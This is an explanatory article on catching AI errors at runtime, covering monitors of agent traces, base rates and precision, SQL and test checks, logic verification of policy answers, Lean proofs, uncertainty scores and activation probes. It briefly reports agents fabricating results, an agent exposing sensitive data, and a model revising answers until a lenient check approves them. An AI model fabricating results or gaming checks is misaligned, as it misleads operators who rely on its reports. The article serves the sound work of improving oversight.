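# How AI mistakes are detected and flagged while a system runs

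## What it means to catch an AI mistake at runtime

Runtime error detection means finding an AI system's mistakes while people are using it, early enough to stop or repair them. Testing before release misses some errors, and once the system is handling real cases, no one has the correct answers to compare its outputs against. Safeguards therefore depend on checks, which are automated procedures that examine an output or a proposed action and return a verdict or a score. If the result looks bad, the check raises a flag, a signal that the output may be wrong. Users and staff can raise flags too. Most recent work concerns large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to generate new text, and agents, which use such a model to take actions through software tools.

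More testing would not remove the need to catch mistakes at runtime. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a review for the US standards agency NIST, point out that evaluators mostly work in controlled settings, which leave out the variety of real use. Organisations then put the systems into new and changing contexts. The models are also typically non-deterministic, so the same input can produce a good output one time and a bad one the next.

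*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how much that inconsistency matters on easy questions. Its benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related questions. Models must, for example, count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, or name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The best five of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, and solved every family when allowed four tries. When a family counted as passed only if the model got all four variants right on every repeated try, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

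Part of that fall is arithmetic. If errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time gets four questions in a row right about 89% of the time, and a chain of 23 such steps is more likely than not to contain an error. A developer who tries each case once will see little of this effect.

The exam does not measure how often models err in ordinary work, though. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the questions overrepresent known weak spots. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). A system that handles only text would make few of these mistakes.

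### From output to correction

Safeguards have very different parts but follow the same sequence. The system produces an output, and one or more checks examine it. Depending on the result, the safeguard releases the output, blocks it, sends it back for another try, or escalates it to a person or to a check that uses more resources. If a mistake gets through, someone has to correct it, and the operator needs a record of what happened at each step.

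*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a September 2025 report from Partnership on AI, defines the automated middle part of this sequence for agents. In its definition, monitoring software tracks the agent's behaviour in real time, flags anomalies, and either halts the run or brings in a human. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups.

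*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) illustrates the loop with an older experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues, in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, planned how to rearrange toy blocks. A validator program checked each plan against the task's rules and goal. Valid plans could go ahead, and invalid ones went back to GPT-4 with feedback for revision. GPT-4's first plans were valid for 40 of the 100 problems, and the total rose to 88 after the rounds of revision. The other 12 problems still had no valid plan, so a safeguard also needs somewhere to send cases that retrying doesn't fix.

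An operator who stores only the final plans sees a system that is right 88% of the time and cannot tell that the model alone is right only 40% of the time. Samani and Atkeson therefore advise recording each of the model's outputs before any other component acts on it. But Partnership on AI found in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that current agent frameworks do not consistently generate the records enterprises need for monitoring.

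Sometimes people first check an AI's output only after it has been released. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes an AI examiner that questioned 247 students about their programs and recorded grades without prior human review. Students could appeal to teaching assistants, who read the transcript and the code. Students filed 23 appeals over 461 graded results, and 13 of those arose from one recurring error, which staff corrected for every affected student. A good record of one error can therefore help staff correct many results. However, appeals are unlikely to reveal grades that are too high, since few students will protest them.

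### Four kinds of mistake

What a check has to look at depends on what has gone wrong.

An output is malformed when it doesn't follow the format that its user or the next program requires. The neon-sign question requires semicolons between the colours. Software that splits the answer at semicolons cannot use a list separated by commas, even if every colour is right. A check can catch this mistake using only the output and the format rule.

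An AI system can make a fluent claim that nothing supports. Researchers usually treat this as a form of hallucination, which Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, define as content that is false, self-contradictory or invented without a reliable basis. In their example, GPT-3 was given incomplete clinical prompts and produced fluent prescriptions with no basis in the case. The text of such a prescription doesn't reveal the error, so a check has to compare it with something else, such as the patient's record.

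Faulty reasoning can produce a correct answer. A physics solution that drops a minus sign in two places can still end on the right number, but the same habit will cause errors in later problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) treats reasoning and final answers separately, using 237 worked solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 79 difficult physics questions. The researchers also reviewed 99 questions closely and found that 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible, so a check that only matched final answers would have rejected some sound work.

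An agent's wrong action can do damage before anyone reads its output. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. They also report that tools for acting directly, by editing files, running code or moving money, grew from 27% of the tools agents use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

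A single failed run may combine several kinds of mistake. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) lists agents that loop, carry one tool's error into the next step, drift from their goal, fabricate results, or take in corrupted content without any visible sign. A check built for one of these failures can miss the others.

### Catch rates, false alarms and the base rate

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and 200 of them are wrong. The base rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong, is 2%. A check examines every output and flags 160 of the 200 wrong ones, so its catch rate (also called recall or sensitivity) is 80%. It misses the other 40, a miss rate of 20%. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 correct outputs, a false-alarm rate of 5%.

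Whoever handles the flags now has 650 cases, of which 160 are real mistakes. Precision, the share of flags that point to a real mistake, is 160 divided by 650, or about one in four. Even at that precision, the check is useful because only 40 of the 9,350 outputs that pass unflagged are wrong. That is an error rate of about 0.4%, down from 2% without the check.

Now suppose the developer improves the model until only 0.2% of outputs are wrong, and leaves the check exactly as it was.

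| Per 10,000 outputs | Base rate 2% | Base rate 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 20 |
| Mistakes caught | 160 | 16 |
| Mistakes missed | 40 | 4 |
| False alarms | 490 | 499 |
| Total flags | 650 | 515 |
| Precision | 25% | 3% |

Mistakes have fallen by nine-tenths but flags by only about a fifth, so just one flag in 32 now marks a real mistake. A better model therefore makes the same check more tiresome to use, and people who review many false alarms tend to miss the real ones.

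The general rule is short. With base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f*,

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When mistakes are rare, almost all outputs are correct, so false alarms far outnumber correct flags. At a base rate of 0.2% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, even a check that caught every mistake would have a precision of just under 4%. To get back to one correct flag in four at the original catch rate, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.5%.

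Precision can also flatter a check. In the block-planning experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues tried GPT-4 as the judge of plans in place of the validator. As Samani and Atkeson recount, it accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected 1 of 55 valid ones. Seven of its eight rejections were right, a precision of 88%, yet its catch rate was only 16%. The high precision owed a lot to the base rate, since nearly half the plans were bad. If only 2% had been bad, the same catch and false-alarm rates would have given a precision of about 15%. (That is a rough figure, since the false-alarm rate rests on one rejected plan.)

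Many checks return a score, so their catch rate and false-alarm rate depend on the threshold, the score above which the check raises a flag. AUROC describes such a check without fixing the threshold. It is the probability that the check scores a randomly chosen wrong output as riskier than a randomly chosen correct one. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Because each comparison uses one wrong output and one correct output, AUROC does not depend on the base rate of errors. This makes it convenient for comparing checks on the same cases, but a team cannot use it alone to predict how many false alarms to expect in a day.

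The monitors in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, which read records of an agent's steps as it works, reached an AUROC of 0.872 and caught 71% of failures at a 5% false-alarm rate. This is close to the performance of the invented check above. At a base rate of 2%, they would catch 142 failures in 10,000 runs and raise the same 490 false alarms. On a new deployment, the monitors' AUROC fell to 0.527, barely better than chance, but recalibrating them on healthy runs there raised it to 0.885.

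Even a very accurate detector can make a system perform worse, depending on how the system responds to a flag. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) built a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 that monitored agents as they worked. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning message. With the undo option, one agent's success rate on a set of multi-step research questions fell from 64% to 38%, while another's stayed at 70%.

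An interruption can rescue a run that was going to fail, but it can also derail one that was going to succeed. If an agent fails at rate *p* without interruptions, and interruptions rescue a share *r* of failing runs and derail a share *d* of succeeding runs, the success rate changes by *pr* − (1 − *p*)*d*. This is a gain only when *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). For one agent on simulated household tasks, a 50-task pilot gave *r* of about 12% and *d* of about 56%, so interrupting would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and in the full test its success rate rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with interruptions.

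*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* reports more encouraging results from rolling back each flagged run and running it again. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% for simply resampling, and raised task success from 52% to 73%. The agents failed often, which left a lot of room for improvement. The researchers also injected some of the failures, and these may be easier to undo than ones that arise naturally.

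### How much checking an agent needs

Partnership on AI warns that monitoring an agent can cost about as much as running it, and that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm the people it is meant to help. Its framework therefore bases the amount of monitoring on three properties of the deployment.

Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. They are high for an agent that can reach personal and financial data, create legal liability through what it writes, alter critical code, or affect someone's health. They are low for one that schedules meetings or summarises documents. In the worked example, at a base rate of 2%, the check raises about three false alarms for each mistake it catches. It is therefore worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping a mistake is more than three times the burden of handling a false alarm, leaving aside the resources needed to run the check.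 At a base rate of 0.2%, the benefit must be more than 31 times the burden. That many false alarms might well be justified to stop a wrong payment, but almost certainly not to stop a clumsy meeting summary.

Reversibility is how easily someone can undo an action. Payments, deletions and sent messages are hard or impossible to take back, while work in a test environment is easy to discard. Actions taken through another company's software fall in between, because they can be undone only in the ways that company allows. An irreversible action has to be checked before it happens, while a reversible one can also be corrected later, as happened through the student appeals.

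An agent's affordances are what its design enables it to do. An agent with a fixed workflow and no memory beyond the current task can go wrong in fewer ways than one that picks and chains its own tools, plans at length and remembers earlier sessions. When an agent has more freedom, an early mistake can spread through many later steps before it becomes visible. Partnership on AI proposes placing checks before actions, during them and across the whole run, because no single control catches every sort of failure.

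The framework ranks deployments, but a firm still has to decide how much checking each rank deserves. Srikumar, who led the Partnership on AI report, and Nguyen argue that firms currently let engineering budgets decide this when the risk should. They also consider the objection that perhaps engineers should restrict what agents can do and worry less about watching them. They reply that restrictions work only against failures someone has predicted. That is fair, but the two approaches are less opposed than this suggests, because restricting an agent lowers its affordances and so reduces the checking it needs. If an agent can draft a payment but cannot send it, the most important check is at the point where a person or another program releases the money.

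## Checking outputs against rules, tests and records

Some checks return a definite yes or no instead of a score. A program can check whether a date is valid, whether a customer number exists, or whether code returns the right value for a given input. These checks need no threshold, and most take little compute. But each one tests something narrower than what the operator cares about, so an output can pass and still be wrong.

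### Formats, ranges and lookups

Suppose an AI system reads invoices and fills in a payment form. The simplest check confirms that every field is present and has the right type, with a date in the date field and a number in the amount field. If the form passes, the payment software can read it, but the values may still be wrong.

Range and consistency rules check the values, for example that the invoice date isn't in the future and that the net amount plus tax equals the total. If the model misreads one digit of the total, the figures no longer add up and the check flags the form, but it doesn't show which of the three figures is wrong. The form still passes if the model copies all three from last month's invoice, because those figures add up. These rules can also cause false alarms, such as when a rule that requires positive amounts rejects a legitimate credit note.

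A lookup compares part of the output with a record that someone else maintains, such as a company's list of suppliers. A pass means that the supplier is on the list, but the model may still have picked the wrong one. A lookup also can't distinguish an invented supplier from a new one that nobody has entered yet.

Citations need the same kind of check, since language models sometimes invent references. The software extracts the title, authors, year and any identifier, then searches a bibliographic index. It compares every field with the result, because a model can attach a real identifier to an invented title. Exact matching rejects real works when a name is misspelt, but loose matching can accept an invented title that resembles a real one. Even a perfect match shows only that the work exists, so a person or a second model usually has to read the work to check whether it supports the claim.

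### Schema-Aware Localisation

Databases suit lookup checks because they hold an exact list of their tables and columns. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) uses that list to check queries that a language model writes in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The model turns a user's English question into SQL, and an Oracle database runs the query. Oracle rejects any query that names a column the database doesn't have.

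When the SAL server starts, it reads the names of all tables and columns from the database and keeps them in memory. For each question, it selects the tables that seem relevant and puts their column names in the model's prompt. The check happens after the model writes the query and before the database runs it.

To find wrong column names, the software first works out which table each abbreviation stands for. In `FROM ORDERS O`, for example, `O` stands for the ORDERS table. The software then checks every reference that begins with `O.` against that table's list of columns. The model might write `O.ORDERDATE` when the column's real name is `O_ORDERDATE`. Missing prefixes like this follow a pattern, so the software corrects them without calling the model again. If no column in the table fits the name, the software returns the query to the model with a list of the invalid references and each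 table's actual columns. It allows two such retries.

The check skips abbreviations that stand for a nested query, and the published procedure releases the result of the second retry without checking it. The column list dates from the last restart, so it can be out of date. Automatic repair also accepts a column whose name merely ends with the name it couldn't find. This is safe in the test database, but in a table with both `ORDER_DATE` and `SHIP_DATE`, the software could replace `DATE` with either one.

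The researchers tested SAL on 500 questions about a standard database of orders, customers and suppliers, using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

| Of 500 queries | Ran without error | Returned the right result |
|---|---|---|
| No column names in the prompt | 12 | 11 |
| Hand-written list of columns | 475 | 310 |
| SAL | 487 | 313 |

Most of the improvement came from telling the model the column names in advance, and a hand-written list did this about as well. Of SAL's 313 correct queries, 276 were right the first time. Automatic repair corrected 22 more and retries corrected 15, so the check raised the success rate from 55% to 63%. Results may be worse elsewhere, because the database has only eight tables and the same team wrote both the questions and the keywords that SAL uses to select tables.

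SAL still failed on 187 questions, and in 174 of them the query ran normally but returned the wrong data. The usual causes were grouping the data at the wrong level, joining tables incorrectly, and dropping or reversing a condition. In the experiment, the software could compare each result with a reference answer and have the model retry if they differed, but this fixed none of the 174. In real use there is no reference answer, so the prototype uses range rules that flag totals that are implausible for the size of the table, text where a number should be, and results that are more than half empty. Mishra and colleagues do not report how many wrong results these rules catch.

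A database query written by an AI model can use real columns, run without errors and return a single number of a believable size, but still be wrong. Say a manager asks for the total value of orders that included an item shipped by air. The model joins the orders table to the items table, keeps the rows marked as air freight, and adds up the order totals. A $1,000 order with three items shipped by air appears three times in the joined table, so it adds $3,000 to the total. Someone could catch this by running the query on a few orders whose total is already known, as long as one of them has at least two items shipped by air.

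### Running code against tests

A software test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A pass shows only that the code gives the expected result for that input. The expected result may also be wrong, particularly if the same model wrote both the code and the test and misunderstood the task both times. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (Leith, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Konstantinou and colleagues in which the expected results that models wrote were accurate less than half the time. The models often recorded what the program did instead of what it should have done.

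*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) points out that passing tests do not prove that incorrect code would fail them. Developers can check this with mutation testing, in which they break the code on purpose, for example by changing a "less than" sign to "greater than", and see whether any test fails.

Leith used it to compare AI-written and human-written tests. The AI-written tests came from Extractor, a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 built over several weeks, mostly deciding for itself when to write a test. The human-written tests came from the large open-source projects Django and Pandas. Leith scored each test individually, first by undoing the code change that came with it and then by planting small faults.

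| | Extractor (AI) | Django (human) | Pandas (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that fail when the original change is undone | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Planted faults caught, in the code that changed | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Planted faults caught, in all code the test covers | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |

Claude's tests were no weaker than the human-written ones. But individual tests of both kinds missed about half of the planted faults, so passing any one of them is weak evidence that the code is correct.

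The true strength of the tests probably lies between the first row and the other two. Undoing a change often creates a fault that is easy to catch, since a test of a new function fails once the function is gone. Planted faults can be unfairly hard to catch, because some don't change what the program does and others are in code that the test was never meant to check. Other tests may also catch faults that one test misses. When Leith ran whole test suites together, they caught 58.8% of planted faults in Extractor and 58.3% in a part of Django of similar size.

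One Extractor test shows that a pass can be almost no evidence that the code works. The function it covers searches for a file by trying three methods in turn, beginning with an exact match on the full path and ending with a partial match. The test was supposed to show that the exact match takes priority, but its sample data held only one file, which the partial match would also find. Leith removed the exact-match code and the test still passed. Adding a second file with a similar path to the sample data would have exposed the fault.

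Planting faults also helps a team decide which tests to review. Of the 42 Extractor tests that caught the smallest share of faults, five were defective, compared with none of the 25 that caught the most. Later models also wrote critically flawed tests less often, at 3.7% in Quay, another open-source project, compared with 10.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models. Leith studied only Python and Claude, so results could differ for other languages and models.

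In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write thorough tests for a described behaviour. They then replaced the code under test with an empty stand-in and ran the tests again to check that they failed. A model also graded the tests against an expert's list of cases they should cover. The best system, GPT-5.4 running in OpenAI's Codex, met all the requirements in 44% of attempts. Agents passed the stand-in check roughly 10 to 15 percentage points more often than they satisfied the expert's list. A missing function is about the easiest fault to detect, so a team that relied on the stand-in check alone would overrate its tests.

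### Turning a policy into logic

A chatbot that answers employees' questions about leave has to follow a handbook, but a program can't test an answer against prose directly. Amazon Web Services sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that translates both the handbook and the answer into logic. It then runs a solver, a program that works out whether one statement follows from others.

A language model translates the policy in advance. In the method described in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, the model works through the document in pieces and writes variables and rules for each. The software then merges variables that have the same meaning, and people can inspect, test and correct the result. In a sample rule from AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, employees are eligible for parental leave if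 they work full-time and have more than 12 months' service.

Now suppose an employee writes that they work full-time, have been there for 18 months and want to know if they can take parental leave. The chatbot says yes. Language models translate the exchange into two premises (full-time, 18 months) and a claim (eligible). The solver combines these with the rule and returns one of several results:

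- **Valid:** the claim follows from the policy and the premises.
- **Invalid:** the claim contradicts them.
- **Satisfiable:** the claim could be true or false, depending on something the exchange leaves out.
- **Impossible:** the premises conflict with the policy, or the policy's own rules conflict.
- **Translation ambiguous:** too few of the models agreed on the meaning. An and colleagues used three models and required all three to agree.

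The service only reports these results. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the customer's own software has to decide whether to release the answer, rewrite it or ask the user for more information.

The solver's reasoning is exact, so most errors come from the translation. The parental leave rule, for example, states who is eligible but not who isn't. If the chatbot tells someone with six months' service that they qualify, that rule alone doesn't contradict the answer, so the result is "satisfiable". The correct answer, that they don't qualify, gets the same result. Most people reading the handbook would understand the 12 months as a requirement, but the logic needs a second rule to make it one.

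Exceptions can also cause errors. An and colleagues translated an airline's refund policy, which first denies refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The translation turned both passages into absolute rules. When an answer correctly stated that one of these excepted passengers could have a refund, the check returned "impossible".

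Other details never reach the solver. In an AWS example, a student says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the check may return "valid". It will probably list the fake note among the parts it could not translate, and AWS advises customers to treat such a list as a warning.

Agreement between models reduces translation errors, but models can agree on a wrong reading. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) discusses the rule that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated. One translation accepts any valid credential, while a stricter one also requires a signed token that authorises payments. The looser version isn't enough if the service must meet the card industry's security standard. Across 20 security rules that experts judged, choosing the most common translation was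 unsafe in 25% of cases.

In Acar and Goldweber's method, a solver ranks the translations from strictest to loosest. A model then checks, one step at a time, whether the extra cases each looser version allows still satisfy the original rule. The resulting choice was safe in all 20 test cases, but the researchers found at least three unsafe choices among 152 further rules.

An and colleagues tested Amazon's service on 377 correct answers to questions about policy documents and 186 that were wrong, incomplete or given to unanswerable questions. They made most of the bad answers by altering good ones, so real mistakes may look different. They ran every case three times and counted an answer as approved only if the result was "valid".

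| Method | Bad answers approved (of 558) | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic check, all three translations agree | 10 | 169 |
| Logic check, two of three agree | 14 | 191 |
| Logic check, one translation | 27 | 317 |
| Three language models judge directly, all agree | 30 | 366 |

At the strictest setting, the check caught 98% of the bad answers but also refused to approve 85% of the correct ones. Approval is informative, since 169 of the 179 approved answers were correct. But a refusal gives the operator very little information, because about 36% of the refused answers were bad, compared with 33% of all the answers in the test.

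The researchers summarise the same result as 99.4% "soundness", meaning that 0.6% of all decisions were wrongful approvals. A check that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. The title of AWS's launch announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), gives a similar figure for accuracy instead of soundness. If accuracy means the share of verdicts that are right, the strictest setting scored 42% in this test.

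An and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that a wrongful approval does far more harm than a delay in a regulated industry. Their argument is reasonable if the operator has somewhere to send the answers that the check refuses. Nobody had corrected the policy translations in this test, so a customer who corrects them may also get better results. With the airline's policy, several hours of human correction raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44 and cut wrongful approvals from two to none. But only about a third of those test cases were new to the people making the corrections.

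The chatbot can also use the solver's explanation to revise its answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The same check guided the revisions and approved the answers, so this doesn't show how many of the approved answers were right. Repeated revision is especially risky with a lenient check, because the model eventually finds an answer that passes. The benchmark included 14 questions that could not be answered from the source documents. After up to ten revisions, the logic check had approved an answer to one of them, while three of the model-based judges had approved answers to all 14.

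### Formal proof

A formal proof can cover every possible input, while a test covers only one. In Lean, a language for writing programs and proofs, someone states a theorem about what a program does. A person or an AI system then writes a proof, and a small program called the kernel verifies each step. The proof can come from an unreliable source as long as the kernel works correctly. It usually does, but Openwall (2026) reports that in July 2026 a bug caused both the kernel and an independent checker to accept a false proof about the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem in arithmetic.

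Passing a proof check guarantees only that the stated theorem holds, which may be less than the user wants. The blog kirancodes.me describes a file-compression program with a proof that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte gives back the original. That theorem would also hold for a program that copied the data without compressing it.

A Claude agent then ran the program more than 105 million times on automatically varied inputs. It found no memory errors in the code that the proofs covered. It did find a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run, and a bug that could make a program stop responding. The proofs covered neither of these, according to a passage quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026).

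AI systems have started to write the theorems too. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that agents working with almost no human help produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems about three real software projects and found bugs in a drone autopilot. The number of theorems doesn't show how much of the intended behaviour they cover, so someone who knows the software still has to read them.

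## Reading a model's own signs of uncertainty

Rules, tests and lookups compare an output with something outside the model, but the operator often has nothing to compare it with. If a user asks a chatbot when a small museum opened, any plausible year will pass a format and range check, and there may be no list of museum openings to search. The model may still show signs that it was guessing, which a check can turn into a risk score.

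A check for uncertainty can read the probabilities the model computed for its words, ask the model how confident it is, compare several answers to the same question, or examine the activity inside the network. The choice often depends on access. Anyone who can use a model can ask it for its confidence or for more answers. Probabilities are available only if the provider releases them. Only someone running the model can examine its internal activity, which limits this method to the developer and, if the model is open-weight, anyone who downloads its parameters and runs it.

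### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next, then picks one. The simplest check, perplexity, averages how improbable the chosen tokens were:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*ₜ)

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the answer and *p*ₜ is the probability of token *t*. An answer has a perplexity of 1 if the model was certain of every token. A three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has a perplexity of about 1.60.

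The model computes these probabilities anyway, so the check takes almost no extra computation. In *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark of hallucination detectors (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), scoring 100 answers from a small model this way took 4.5 seconds.

Averaging can hide a single low-probability token in a long answer. If 299 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one digit of a date has a probability of 0.05, the perplexity is 1.02, compared with 1.01 if the digit also had a probability of 0.99. A check can avoid this by scoring each token separately. A harder problem is that a low probability may reflect a choice of wording rather than uncertainty about the fact. A model that consistently gives the year as 1911 might still split its probability between "opened in 1911" and "has been open since 1911".

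Access to token probabilities is also getting worse in one respect. Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and commercial providers do not release the token probabilities for that reasoning, as Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) point out in *SELFDOUBT*.

### Stated confidence and visible doubt

A system can ask any model to rate its confidence in an answer. In OpenHalDet, the software sends the question and answer back to the model that wrote the answer and requests a confidence between 0 and 1. The risk score is one minus that number. This adds one short model call, with about three tokens of output.

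Stated confidence was a weak signal across four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with an average AUROC of between 0.58 and 0.64. It did better on a 70-billion-parameter model, at 0.65 to 0.80 on seven datasets. Pandey and colleagues got an average of 0.745 from seven reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. The tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but those from small models may understate how useful stated confidence is with stronger ones.

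A related method, self-evaluation, prompts the model to judge whether its answer is correct and measures the probability it assigns to that verdict. Li and colleagues found this more informative than the model's stated confidence, with averages of 0.67 to 0.72 on the same four small models. Self-evaluation works best with access to token probabilities, and it added about 68 tokens per answer.

When a model shows its reasoning, a check can also look for doubt in the text. Pandey and colleagues count hedges such as "maybe" and signs of checking such as "let me check", using word lists built separately for each model. Their score is

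*h* / (*v* + 1)

where *h* is the number of hedges and *v* the number of checking phrases. Four hedges and one checking phrase give a score of 2.

About a quarter of the 5,455 answers had no hedges, and 96% of those were right, compared with roughly 80% of all answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, more than half the answers had no hedges, and 98% of those were right. Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception. Only seven of its 775 answers had no hedges, and three of the seven were wrong.

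Adding stated confidence to the hedging score raised the average AUROC to 0.79. Three of the seven models, including Claude and Gemini, show only a summary of their reasoning, which the provider can rewrite at any time. An operator who relies on the hedging score would have to rebuild its word lists whenever the summaries change style.

### Agreement across repeated samples

A model that is guessing will often give a different answer when asked again. One way to detect guessing is to run the same question through the model several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and measure how much the answers differ.

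One such method, SelfCheckGPT, compares each sentence of the original answer with the new answers. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, a smaller language model estimates the probability that each new answer contradicts the sentence. The software averages those probabilities for each sentence and uses the highest average as the score for the whole answer.

Semantic entropy measures the spread of meanings among the samples. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, designed it to catch what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. It works in three steps:

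1. The model answers the same question several times.
2. A second program groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together only if each implies the other, so "It opened in 1911" and "The museum has been open since 1911" fall into one group.
3. The software works out each group's share of the probability and computes the entropy.

The formula is

*H* = −Σ *p*꜀ ln *p*꜀

where *p*꜀ is the share of group *c*. In the simplest version, that is the fraction of samples in the group. If the software has the probability of each sampled answer, it can weight the answers accordingly.

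Suppose the model answers the museum question ten times, giving 1911 six times, 1913 three times and 1921 once. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so

*H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

Ten different years would give the maximum entropy for ten samples, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural). If all ten answers are 1911, the entropy is zero, even if the museum opened in 1931.

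The entropy also describes the question more than any particular answer. In the example, the entropy is 0.90 whether the chatbot showed the user 1911, which most of the samples support, or 1921, which only one supports. So a system that uses semantic entropy should also check that the answer it shows comes from the largest group.

Repeated sampling in its basic form needs no special access, but it takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues generated five extra answers per question, and semantic entropy took 444 seconds per 100 questions, about a hundred times as long as perplexity. Pandey and colleagues used ten samples, which took about ten times as much computation as answering once. The added computation is large for reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens per answer.

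Long answers are also a problem for the method, because two correct biographies of the same person may mention different events. Neither then implies the other, so the method counts them as different meanings. Researchers avoid this by splitting the text into smaller claims and measuring agreement on each, which adds still more calls.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers that the network's layers compute as it processes text. The simplest kind is linear:

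*p* = σ(**w** · **h** + *b*)

Here **h** is the list of activations at one token, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The developer finds the weights **w** and the constant *b* by training on examples already labelled right or wrong.

A probe takes little compute to run because it uses activations the model already produces. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, a 2026 paper on training such probes, reports that the probe takes 1 to 7 milliseconds per answer, while generating the text takes 4.3 seconds. Most of the effort goes into obtaining labelled data to train the probe.

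Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that score every token as the model writes it. The probes target invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because it is clear where an entity begins and ends, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence.

To get training data, the researchers asked models for long, detailed answers on subjects such as law, biology and the lives of famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the answers and labelled it as supported or not. The researchers trained the main probes on about 25,000 answers from five models, including some short answers to trivia questions. Because an error may be in just one part of an entity, such as the last digits of "born in 2002", the training pushed the probe to give a high score to at least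 one token in a false entity and a low score to every token in a true one.

These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta:

| | AUROC, long answers | Catch rate at 10% false alarms, long answers | AUROC, trivia answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.81 |
| Semantic entropy, adapted for long answers | 0.71 | 39% | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.95 |
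| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 72% | 0.98 |

Training the LoRA probe also slightly adjusts the model's layers, which can change what the model writes. When the researchers added a penalty for such changes on a smaller Llama model, the probe kept an AUROC of 0.89 and the model's outputs stayed almost the same.

The probes are clearly better than the uncertainty scores here, but a false-alarm rate of 10% per entity is high, because an answer with 40 correct names and dates would get about four false flags. The researchers also tried stopping the model and answering "I don't know" whenever any token scored too high. Reducing hallucinations meaningfully this way also removed about half of the correct answers, and the researchers conclude that the probes are not yet reliable enough for production.

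The labels contain errors, which limits what these figures can show. A person who checked 50 of Claude's labels agreed with 84% of them. When the researchers planted errors in text from Wikipedia, the labelling process missed about a fifth of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. The method also isn't designed to catch false statements about real things, such as a real ruling attributed to a real judge who didn't issue it.

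Later work has tried to make probes useful in more situations. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used the same set of questions to build a system that corrects the text. One probe finds factual claims and another estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks false, the model has to keep, retract or correct it. Further probes score the correction, and the researchers used those scores as the reward in training.

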